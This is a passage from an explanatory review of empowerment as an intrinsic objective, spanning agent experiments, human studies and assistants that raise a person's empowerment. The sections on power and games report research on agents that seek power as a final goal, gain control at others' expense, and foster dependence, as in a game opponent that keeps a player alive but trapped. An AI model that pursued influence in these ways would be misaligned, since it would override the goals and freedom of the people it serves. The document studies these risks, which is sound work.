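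The two objectives still differ because skill discovery gives an agent a set of skills, while empowerment compares the situations in which the agent might use them. Skills may also be useless even if an observer can tell them apart. For example, a robot could score the full 3 bits by lying on the floor in eight different poses if the observer can see every joint.

### Unreliable outcomes, unused options and settling

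An agent that maximises empowerment avoids unreliable outcomes even when they are valuable, because noise lowers empowerment and the formula doesn't account for how much an outcome matters. Suppose a treatment cures three out of four patients who would otherwise stay ill. A doctor who can give or withhold it has 0.56 bits of empowerment over a patient's health, while a light switch that always works provides 1 bit.

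The right fix depends on where the unreliability comes from. If the agent can correct its course as it goes, as on the windy bridge that Tiomkin and colleagues designed, a closed-loop measure removes much of the problem. If the agent has a poor model, it needs to collect more data. Neither fix helps the doctor, because her uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model and she can do nothing more once the patient has taken the drug, so she needs a reward for curing people.

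A second failure is to keep options open without ever using them. The agent that could not climb counted the locations beneath it as reachable, since it could dig down to them. It never did, because digging would have trapped it and left it with fewer options. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return.

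The maximum occupancy principle goes further than empowerment by rewarding an agent for actually taking varied paths through its actions and states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares the two objectives in a grid world where agents have to find food. When an agent following the principle had plenty of energy, it varied its actions and often switched between food sources. When its energy was low, it behaved almost as predictably as the empowerment agent, which always took the action with the highest score.

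Agents also settle in one place. From about turn 700, the climbing agent in the block world stayed at the top of its staircase, and some agents that built an island one block wide stood still on it. Sometimes this happens because the agent has a short horizon or follows a rule that looks only one move ahead. If every neighbouring state scores lower, the agent stays put even when a much better state lies a few steps beyond. The empowerment agent in the food-gathering grid looked five steps ahead and explored only its own neighbourhood. A longer horizon helps, but it makes the calculation much slower or, with a fixed number of samples, less accurate. Adding up future empowerment, as in Leibfried and colleagues' equation, also gives an agent a reason to pass through a narrow corridor to a better room. In the block world, estimation errors from random sampling sometimes moved agents out of positions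 where they would otherwise have stayed.

An agent that maximises empowerment can get stuck in the state where its empowerment is highest, and neither a longer horizon nor better planning helps once it is there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, gives the example of an agent that gets stuck on a switch because the switch has many settings and responds predictably. It compares this to people getting hooked on computer games, and describes the problem as probably unsolvable from the agent's side. A changing world could help, and so could rivals who compete for the same resources and force the agent to defend its position or find a new one. Rivals who submit or behave very regularly would leave the agent in control. Other proposals are to reward gains in empowerment instead of its level, or to add a reward for learning.

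### Gaining control at other agents' expense

Most of this work involved a single agent. In 2026 Shah and colleagues studied groups, starting with two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled only its own motor and tried to maximise its influence over its own angle. If one was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. If their strengths were similar, both could get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have.

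Shah and colleagues changed one agent's objective to maximising the other's empowerment. The second agent then reached the upright position in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone, and in more such cases when the helping agent had more torque.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to align with their neighbours. Without an empowerment objective, the flock soon flew in one direction, and average empowerment fell as each agent lost control over its heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. A related objective, which rewards an agent for the number of different views it could reach, produced cohesive, aligned flocks in earlier work by other researchers. Shah and colleagues attribute part of the difference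 to what the agents sense.

When 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of a single leader, they aligned with each other and the leader flew the opposite way. The followers increased the leader's empowerment by giving up their own freedom of direction. An altruistic objective therefore may not protect agents whose empowerment it does not count.

### Coupled empowerment in games

Game designers face this choice directly when they program a companion for a human player. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, gave a companion three quantities to maximise together:

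score = 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment is the companion's potential influence on what the player perceives. The companion takes the action with the highest expected score, given what the player might do next. The researchers found the score's weights by trial and error and tested the rule in a simple game with rooms, corridors and armed enemies.

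The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, even when it was in no danger. It followed the player through narrow corridors, where its own empowerment was low, because it would otherwise have lost its influence over the player. It also tried to stay out of the player's way. When one enemy was about to kill the player and another threatened the companion, the companion saved the player and died.

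Two problems required changes to the model. In many games a wounded character is as capable as a healthy one until it dies, so a companion that looked only two moves ahead did nothing while the player lost health. The researchers made actions fail more often as health fell, which let the companion detect the harm earlier. The companion also sometimes fled from the player, even with the two scores coupled, because its model treated shooting it as just as likely as any other player action. The researchers then had the companion assume that the player would not attack, by ignoring player actions that would probably kill it.

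In a sequel, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius created an opponent by reversing the sign of the player's empowerment. On a platform surrounded by lava, the opponent pushed the player in and blocked the way back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive without letting them escape. It did this because being able to influence a living player added to its own empowerment. When the researchers gave that empowerment less weight, the opponent let the player die.

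The companion's score also rewards influence over the player, so the player's own empowerment must count for more than any benefit from keeping the player dependent. Both papers describe behaviour in a few hand-built scenarios, and neither tested it with human players. Later work on AI assistants dropped the other terms and maximised only the human's empowerment.

### Power as a means and as an end

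Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals lead an agent to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive and gaining resources. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports that earlier research predicts much the same behaviour from agents that maximise empowerment, namely survival, gathering resources and modifying the environment. This overlap is unsurprising, since the founders chose the measure to capture what money, rank and blood sugar have in common. But an agent with some other final goal gathers power to use it, and may give it up once the goal is within reach. An agent that maximises empowerment has power as its final goal, so it has no reason to stop gathering it or to use up what it has.

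Alexander Turner and four co-authors formalised instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined a state's power as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. They proved that in fully observed worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options available. "Most" means that for any reward function, at least half of the ways to shuffle its rewards among states make keeping more options optimal. The theorems concern perfectly optimal agents and do not establish that training produces agents that seek power.

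They also concern a different quantity from channel capacity. The two often agree because more reachable outcomes tend to raise both, but noise affects them differently. For example, a device might aim at any of eight outcomes, hitting its target 60% of the time and otherwise landing on one of the other seven at random. It provides 0.91 bits of empowerment, less than the 1 bit of a perfect two-way switch. If each outcome has an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the agent always aims for the best one, it gets 0.71 on average with the eight-way device and 0.67 with the switch. The unreliable device therefore gives the agent more power when averaged over goals, but an agent that maximises empowerment would choose the switch.

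## Whether people seek empowerment

If the behavioural empowerment hypothesis is right, a person with no particular goal should act as if she were maximising her influence over what she perceives. Everyday life provides little evidence for or against this, because people usually have other reasons to seek influence. Psychologists have therefore studied babies, who have few plans, and people playing games that offer no prize.

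### Babies and mobiles

In the 1970s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to the mobile above the crib, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months learned to move it, varying their kicks and watching what happened. In a similar experiment, John Watson used a pressure-sensitive pillow that let babies set off a mobile by turning their heads.

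Yiu and colleagues, who review these studies, argue that seeing the mobile move can't have been the whole reward. Babies kept kicking or turning their heads after they had stopped watching, apart from a brief glance to check that the action had worked. Babies in Watson's study also smiled and cooed when the mobile responded to them, but not when it moved regardless of what they did. Rovee-Collier wrote that the babies' control over the consequences "seems to have become the reward."

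In a 2023 version of the experiment by Sloan, Jones and Kelso, babies alternated between kicking and lying still. A baby that only wanted to see the mobile move would have kicked all the time. Yiu and colleagues interpret the alternation as a strategy that increases empowerment. But by the standard definition, the ribbon gives the baby about 1 bit of empowerment whether or not the baby alternates. The baby learns that the ribbon works by alternating, because a baby that never stops kicking can't know whether the mobile would have moved anyway. A baby that wanted to learn about its surroundings and didn't care about control would also alternate, and the smiles in Watson's study are consistent with either motive.

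### Choosing what to make in a game

Researchers have better records for adults. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players receive no payment. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, and life and clay make a human. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements.

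The researchers scored each element by how many others it can help make. A human can help make 83, while an alien can help make only a UFO. This count is closely related to channel capacity. If "nothing happens" also counts as a result, a player who owns every possible partner has log₂ 84 ≈ 6.4 bits of empowerment over her next combination with a human, and 1 bit with an alien.

Players don't know the game's full list of recipes, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate which combinations would probably work and what they would make. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one that she could have chosen instead. The rival explanation was that people try whatever they have used least. It gives an element the value

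U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of combinations tried so far and t is how often the player has used that element. A model with both quantities predicted choices best, with a coefficient of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. Players were also more likely to continue after making elements with many uses. Recent success as such had the opposite effect.

Two other checks make the result look more modest. A tendency to reuse recent elements had a coefficient of 1.76, far larger than either, although this is partly because the game leaves elements in the play area after a failed attempt. Avoiding combinations that obviously won't work also counts as seeking empowerment, since a failed combination leads to nothing. When the researchers matched each chosen combination with an alternative that would also succeed or also fail, the coefficient for empowerment, now based on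 the true recipes, was only 0.08. With more than four million choices, that is still clearly different from zero.

Brändle and colleagues also ran two smaller versions of the game with paid participants. In Tiny Alchemy, 97 people combined elements with ordinary names and pictures. In Tiny Pixels, 98 people played with the same recipes but with scrambled pictures and nonsense names. Empowerment predicted choices in Tiny Alchemy (coefficient 0.30) but not in Tiny Pixels (−0.05). The researchers conclude that removing the meaning eliminates the drive for empowerment. A simpler reading is that Tiny Pixels players may have wanted elements with many uses just as much, but could not guess which ones those were.

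Children seem to rely on empowerment less than adults do. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024) found that children playing the same kind of game were less likely to look for elements with many uses and more likely to be guided by uncertainty. The gap narrowed with age, which fits the idea that people are more open to influence early in life and exert more of it later. A follow-up experiment indicated that the gap came from a difference in strategy rather than in background knowledge.

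Even for adults, Little Alchemy can't show that people want empowerment for its own sake. The only thing to do in the game is make new elements, and elements with many uses are the best way to make more. Someone who cared only about completing the collection would choose them too.

### Three star machines

Yiu and colleagues separated control from variety in an experiment with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines turn a medium-sized star into a new star. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot:

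- The constant machine made the same size of star from every slot. Some participants saw it make only large stars, others only medium ones.
- The matching machine made a large star from the large slot, a medium star from the medium slot and a small star from the small slot.
- The random machine made stars of all three sizes, with no relation to the slot.

A narrator used each slot three times, so participants saw 27 results, which stayed on the screen. For someone who chooses a slot and then sees the star, empowerment is variety minus noise. This is 0 − 0 = 0 bits for the constant machine, 1.58 − 0 = 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) for the matching machine, and 1.58 − 1.58 = 0 bits for the random machine. Yiu and colleagues describe the constant machine as purely controllable, but the choice of slot doesn't change its result, so "controllable" here only means predictable. If leaving a machine alone also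 counts as an action, the scores become 1, 2 and 1 bits, and the constant and random machines still tie.

Participants then had to make things they had not seen the machines make. When the researchers added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the new slot on the matching machine. When asked for hats of three sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. The third task was to make light bulbs of different brightness, so participants had to guess that a machine controlling size would also control brightness. For a dim bulb, 48% of children and 69% of adults chose correctly. All these results were above chance. The random machine could have produced any of these things, but few participants relied on it. For the hats, children used it 23% of the time and adults 8%.

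These tasks show that people recognise control and know how to use it, but not that they value it. Each task set a target, so anyone who wanted to hit it would use the machine that could do so reliably. The last part of the experiment is more informative about motivation. Participants chose one machine to keep, first for making new things at work and then for play.

| Machine | Empowerment | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
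|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 bits | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Matching | 1.58 bits | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Random | 0 bits | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

Yiu and colleagues give only some of these percentages, but the others can be calculated from their test statistics. They also report in their preprint that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine for work, which is impossible if 75% chose the matching one. The test statistic for that choice, −6.20, corresponds to 8 adults out of 120, or 6.7%.

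Adults and children both preferred the matching machine for work. A significantly larger share of each group chose the random machine for play than for work, and children's choices for play were spread almost evenly over all three machines. An agent that maximised empowerment would choose the matching machine for both purposes. Adults also chose the constant machine for work more often than the random one, although the two have equal empowerment, presumably because a predictable machine is at least good for making one thing.

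The shift in play counts against the idea that everyone wants as much control as possible for its own sake, and so against assuming that a person would be happiest in an environment she fully controlled. The reason for the shift is less clear. People may enjoy surprise. They may also have suspected a hidden pattern in the random machine, since they had seen only nine of its stars, and wanted to work it out. The children may have been guessing, since guessing would also produce an even split. Most adults still preferred controllable variety when they had no task, which is the study's best evidence that people like control even when they don't need it. But each person made only one choice and didn't get to play with the machine afterward. The study also didn't include a machine that offered partial control, as most games do.

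In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines that each varied both the size and the brightness of the stars. The slot determined size on one machine and brightness on the other, and the remaining feature was random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the correct slot, compared with 12.5% by chance. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. Both machines provide 1.58 bits of empowerment, so the amount of empowerment can't explain why most participants chose the machine that controlled the feature they had been asked to change.

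### Causal learning and empowerment gain

Yiu and colleagues use these experiments to argue more generally that learning an accurate causal model of the world necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing its empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model. They start from the interventionist theory of causation, which holds that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Channel capacity is causal in much the same sense. An agent that looks for actions with varied and reliable results will therefore discover causes, and knowing them will let it produce more results.

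They add that people can gain empowerment by correcting their beliefs about the world, as a scientist does, or by changing the world to fit their plans, as an engineer does. For example, pressing a car's accelerator makes the car move only because someone built it to work that way.

Experiments with toddlers suggest that early causal learning depends on action. In one experiment described by Yiu and colleagues, 24-month-olds watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car into the same block. Other toddlers saw the car move by itself. They looked towards the light when it was due to come on, so they had learned the connection, but they did not push the car to produce it. At around four, children start to use correlations alone to work out how to produce an effect.

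However, the word "necessarily" is too strong. Learning how the moon causes tides does not let anyone move the moon. A pedestrian who discovers that the button at a crossing is disconnected has a better causal model, but no more influence than before and less than she thought she had. Conversely, someone who receives the keys to an automatic car gains a lot of influence without learning how a gearbox works. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that current theories of causal learning and empowerment are not formally connected.

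*Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Dai and Gopnik, 2025) tested the connection between empowerment and causal learning in two experiments with adults. In the first, about 40 people had up to ten minutes to combine objects in a virtual pot and discover a hidden rule. Participants had 49% higher odds of choosing a combination for each standard deviation increase in its empowerment. The corresponding increases were 12% for information gain and 10% for entropy, a measure of how widely someone explores. Participants then predicted the results of twelve new combinations. Only empowerment was related to their accuracy, with 41% higher odds of a correct answer per standard deviation. However, adding all three measures to a model barely improved its predictions of accuracy.

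In the second experiment, 40 adults built objects to find out which features activated a detector. The detector responded 80% of the time to a fully correct object and 20% of the time otherwise. Both empowerment and information gain predicted which tests people chose and how well they identified the right features. Participants in both experiments earned a bonus for good performance, so they had a reason to prefer informative actions. The researchers didn't assign anyone to seek more or less empowerment, so good learners may simply have found more effective actions.

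The star machines' designers write of empowerment gain, an increase in empowerment over time, rather than its level:

Gₜ = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁

Suppose someone is given the matching machine without knowing what its slots do. The machine could already give her 1.58 bits of empowerment, but she believes she has close to zero. As she works out the slots, the empowerment she believes she has rises to 1.58 bits and stays there. If the level of empowerment motivates her, she should be happy to go on making stars indefinitely. If gains in empowerment motivate her, she should get bored once she has mastered the machine. A fourth slot with a new size would then bring her to 2 bits, a gain of 0.42, and should briefly revive her interest.

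Gains in empowerment explain boredom after mastery better than the level of empowerment does, but the star experiments did not test this explanation. The machines differed in their level of empowerment, and nobody used one long enough to get bored. Many artificial agents can't represent the difference between level and gain well. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) points out that agents designed to maximise empowerment often assume a fixed model of the world, so they don't account for how exploration could improve that model.

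Over a long period, seeking gains in empowerment differs less from seeking a high level of it than it appears to. The gains in a lifetime add up to final empowerment minus initial empowerment, so a person who maximised the total would still want to end up with as much as possible, though she would get no reward for staying at the same level. A motive based on learning progress also predicts boredom after mastery. Giving an expert a second tool whose workings she already knows could distinguish that motive from one based on empowerment gain. The tool would increase her empowerment but not her knowledge, so only the motive based on empowerment gain predicts that she would be interested.

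### A motive or a by-product

People who explore a lot tend to end up with more influence, whatever their motive, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether they were seeking it. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with the computer game Crafter. In the study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes. They could gather food, make tools and fight monsters, but had no score and no instructions about what to achieve.

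The researchers used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to estimate one-step empowerment in each state a player had experienced, then added up the results. In both groups, players with higher totals also reached more of the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe. But the total depends on how much a player explores. Actions she has not tried count as having unpredictable results, which gives her little empowerment, and every new state she learns to influence adds to the sum. A player driven purely by novelty would therefore also accumulate empowerment. The entropy of the states that players visited was also related to their progress.

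Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment continued to rise steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that people might explore at first to find new states and later to gain influence. They did not train an artificial agent to maximise empowerment, because the calculation would have been too demanding, so we don't know whether such an agent would play like a person.

Players may also have been pursuing goals of their own. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as wanting to get a tree, reached many more milestones (correlation 0.80). The sample is tiny, and successful children may have had more goals to talk about. Still, a child who wants a pickaxe has to gain influence over her surroundings to make one, even if influence doesn't interest her.

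A stronger test would let people make a small sacrifice for control that they could not use to earn more, learn more or reach any other goal. If they consistently did so, the most plausible reason would be that they value control itself. In Little Alchemy, Crafter and the causal-learning tasks, influence always helped with something else that participants might have wanted.

### Flow and the feeling of control

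Flow is the state of being immersed in what one is doing. Yiu and colleagues cite *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022) as evidence that flow is related to empowerment. The theory was inspired by empowerment, but it uses a different quantity, I(M;E), the mutual information between a means M and an end E. M is a state that someone tries to bring about, such as hitting a bullseye, and E is the outcome she is after. The quantity is high when the outcome is uncertain in advance and M determines it, regardless of how much influence the person has over M. Melnikoff and colleagues give the example of a slot machine, where the symbols completely determine the payout but the player has no control over the symbols.

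In the main experiments, people played a game in which they had to press the space bar before a tile disappeared. A hit changed the chance of winning a small jackpot. The researchers varied how often players hit the tile and how reliably a hit led to a jackpot. In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 participants, people rated versions with higher I(M;E) as more immersive and engaging. Across versions, the flow predicted from these ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with I(M;E).

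The game also separates the feeling of control from actual influence. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard describes the sense of agency as the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. When Melnikoff and colleagues asked players how much control they felt they had over the outcome, the ratings also increased with I(M;E). But which tiles players could hit was set in advance. Some tiles disappeared after 250 milliseconds, which is almost impossibly fast, and the others after 750 milliseconds, which gives people plenty of time. Players who missed felt they had been slightly too slow, although trying harder would hardly ever have helped.

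Players did have some influence, because they could choose not to press. Suppose every hit wins and every miss loses. I(M;E) is then 0.72 bits whether players can hit 20% or 80% of the tiles, but the empowerment from choosing whether to press is 0.11 bits at 20% and 0.62 bits at 80%. The theory of flow predicts that both versions are equally absorbing, while a theory based on actual influence would predict that the 80% version is much more absorbing.

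The third experiment, with 236 participants, made this difference clearer. In one version of the game, a miss cost two cents half the time and nothing otherwise. In the other versions, the result of a miss was always the same. The added uncertainty raised I(M;E) from 1 bit to 1.5 bits but left the players' empowerment at 0.32 bits, because they could not affect whether a given miss cost them money. They still reported more flow when the cost of a miss was uncertain.

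Taking part still mattered in a fourth experiment with 941 people, where flow increased with the mutual information between hits and jackpots for those who played the game, but not for those who only watched. In a fifth, 397 people found rock, paper, scissors more absorbing than a game of odds and evens. The computer chose its moves at random in both, so players had no influence over whether they won. I(M;E) was 1.58 bits in the first game and 1 bit in the second. However, if the player's own hand counts as part of what she perceives, her empowerment has the same values, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two theories. Together, the experiments suggest that people can be absorbed by an activity in which they have little real influence, provided they are taking part and the outcome is uncertain.

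People can also judge how much control a situation offers before they act. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) define this sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. They distinguish three ways to measure it: the number of distinct actions available, the number of states a person can certainly reach, and the number she might reach. Their own measure combines these, using the probability of reaching each possible next state with the best available action. A parameter ℓ determines how much weight certainty gets. Values above 1 favour states the person can certainly reach, values below 1 favour states she might reach, and a value of exactly 1 is equivalent to counting distinct actions.

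Two hypothetical rooms with two actions each illustrate the difference. In the first, each action leads reliably to one square. In the second, each action leads at random to one of two squares, so a player might reach any of four. If a gold coin appears at random on one of eight squares, a player who knows where it is and picks the best action has a 25% chance of getting it in either room. Both rooms also provide 1 bit of empowerment, so a preference for one of them shows whether someone values certainty or possibility.

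Modirshanechi and colleagues had 71 participants choose between such rooms in 132 trials. The combined measure best explained the choices of 50 participants, and counting actions best explained those of 17. Of the 50, 18 favoured certainty and 32 favoured possibility, meaning that the 32 judged a room where they might reach many squares to offer more control than one where they were sure to reach a few. People who reported a stronger belief that they controlled their own lives tended to lean towards possibility, though the researchers say they need more data to examine this. The rooms were only useful for collecting gold, so the experiment shows how people judge control when they expect to need it, not whether they want it for its own sake.

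## Assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment

A companion in a game has to help a player whose plans it does not know, and software that helps people with real tasks has the same problem. The usual solution is to infer what the person wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program observes someone's behaviour, infers a reward function that would explain it, and then acts to increase that reward. An assistant that raises empowerment instead tries to expand what the person can do and leaves the choice of goal to her, so it does not need to infer a reward function.

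An assistant can misjudge a person's goal because people act against their own aims, don't always know what they want, and change their minds. The list of goals it chooses from may also omit the real one. *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that she wants door B and opens only that. A robot that tried to raise her empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because she is too big to fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

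Even an assistant that knows a person's goal has to decide how much to do itself. Suppose heavy objects block a hallway. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. If it is rewarded only when she arrives, it has no reason to prefer either. Clearing the path raises her empowerment because she can then walk wherever she likes. While the robot carries her, her own actions have no effect on where she ends up.

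### Clearing a path and steadying a spacecraft

Du and colleagues add the person's estimated empowerment to the assistant's other rewards:

R = R₀ + c × E(person)

Here R₀ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment.

They first tested this on a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. With the person in the middle of the grid, one assistant inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct. It always succeeded, and she needed 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the candidates didn't include the real goal, and to 50% when they included every cell. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

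The inference assistant failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, so both stayed stuck. A real person would probably have objected. The experiment shows that empowerment is a good fallback when the assistant has little idea of the goal, but takes extra time when the goal is easy to guess.

Du and colleagues needed a faster estimate for a test with real people, so they simulated ten random futures from the current state and used the variance of the end states in place of empowerment. Variance measures how far apart the end states are, whereas empowerment depends on how many can be distinguished. Two distinguishable positions 20 metres apart have a variance of 100 but provide only 1 bit of empowerment, while ten spaced a metre apart have a variance of about 8 and provide 3.3 bits. Variance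 also includes random changes the person doesn't control, so a gust of wind that throws someone left or right at random would raise her score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes little noise, and the same amount everywhere.

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot received the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags, and could override what the player did. Each person played 50 games with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus, in an order that varied between participants. Players succeeded in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus.

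The bonus doubled the success rate because the copilot learned to slow and steady the craft, but this is weaker evidence that it gave the players more control. Their comments suggested that they had gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The variance also measured where the craft could go, whether the player or the copilot was steering. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to many places and a landed one can't.

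### Learning which futures depend on the person

Random simulations work poorly in complicated worlds, where most random sequences of actions achieve nothing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations, which trains neural networks to estimate a person's influence from records of her actions and what followed.

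The method also changes the quantity. Channel capacity assumes the best possible choice of action probabilities, but the assistant only has records of how the person actually behaves. Myers and colleagues use the mutual information under that behaviour, which they call effective empowerment:

E = average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ), summed over t

Here aₜ is the person's action, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and γ gives later terms less weight. Someone at a fork who takes the left path nine times out of ten has 1 bit of empowerment but only 0.47 bits of effective empowerment.

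This keeps the assistant from spending effort on options the person never uses. But it no longer measures what someone could do, so the owner who never touches her dimmer would score zero. An assistant could also raise a person's score by leading her into situations where she acts less predictably, whether or not she likes them.

To estimate the mutual information, the method learns three representations, each a list of numbers:

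- φ describes the current state together with the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′ describes the current state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's.
- ψ describes a later state.

Training adjusts these so that φ and φ′ match the ψ of the future that really followed, and not the ψ of futures taken from other moments in the records. The assistant's reward is then

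r = (φ − φ′) · ψ

Apart from a constant, this reward equals the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the later state given the person's action, divided by its probability when the action is not known. If her action did not affect the later state, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The assistant learns by trial and error which actions make the reward high over time.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants:

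√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the reward the person earns, averaged over the goals she might have, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least some average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and a person whose possible goals are spread evenly over all combinations of states. Real people care a great deal about a few outcomes and not at all about most, so their goals don't fit the last assumption. The inequality also gives only a minimum, so an assistant could raise effective empowerment while the person's actual reward fell.

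The new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method on the grid with two blocks, but learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues then ran tests in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

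| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance (Du and colleagues) | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method had the highest score in every kitchen. In one game, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. But reward inference did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the results are weak evidence of what a good version of reward inference could do. No real people took part. The assistant also needs to see the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

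### Writing the predictable text

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next piece of code. If a suggestion is long, it is likely to include a decision the programmer would have made differently, and she then has to find and fix that part. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to stop before such decisions. Their method, called Empower, prepares the training examples in four steps:

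1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each token (a word or part of a word) of the real continuation was, given the text before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and stop just before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and no further.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The product of the first four probabilities is 0.83, and the product of all five is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

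The method needs no ratings from users and no guess about what the program is for. Its connection to empowerment is an upper bound. Let X be the next token the person would write and F the later text. Then:

I(X ; F) = H(X) − H(X | F) ≤ H(X)

All terms are conditional on the text so far. If the next token is easy to predict, H(X) is small, so the person can't have much effective empowerment in writing it. Ellis and colleagues estimate H(X) from a single sample, as the negative log of the probability the language model gave the actual next token. They call this a rough approximation.

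The bound justifies letting the assistant write predictable text, but it doesn't show that the remaining text is important. A programmer's choice between two equally good variable names is hard to predict but makes little difference. Predictable text can also be important, such as a line that deletes old files. If nearly everyone would write that line, the bound treats writing it as a low-empowerment action, while the original definition would count the programmer's ability to leave it out, even if she rarely does. The bound also covers only the text the assistant takes over, and doesn't prove that the programmer has more influence afterwards.

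Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with simulated programmers on 554 competitive programming problems. One language model simulated the programmer, and a smaller model served as the assistant. The programmer accepted or rejected each of the assistant's suggestions, then wrote up to ten tokens. According to the paper's abstract, Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning.

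The detailed results match the 192% gain in only one of the six pairings of programmer and assistant. When Llama-3.1-8B assisted Llama-3.3-70B, the programmer solved 28.2% of the problems with Empower and 9.7% with a baseline version trained to write the next 20 tokens. In the other pairings, the gain over the same kind of baseline was between 31% and 151%. The baseline was also weak, since the programmer solved 17.0% of the problems with Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, which makes Empower's gain over the unmodified model 66%. Empower still had the highest success rate in every pairing, though in one it led an unmodified model limited to ten tokens by only 21.8% to 19.8%. The comparison does not include a programmer working alone, so it does not show how much any of the assistants helped. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* keeps the results of a study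 with real programmers but drops the 192% figure.

In that study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent up to 25 minutes on it without help, then up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues had lowered Empower's threshold from 0.80 to about 0.06, so its suggestions went well beyond the nearly certain text it had been limited to in the simulations.

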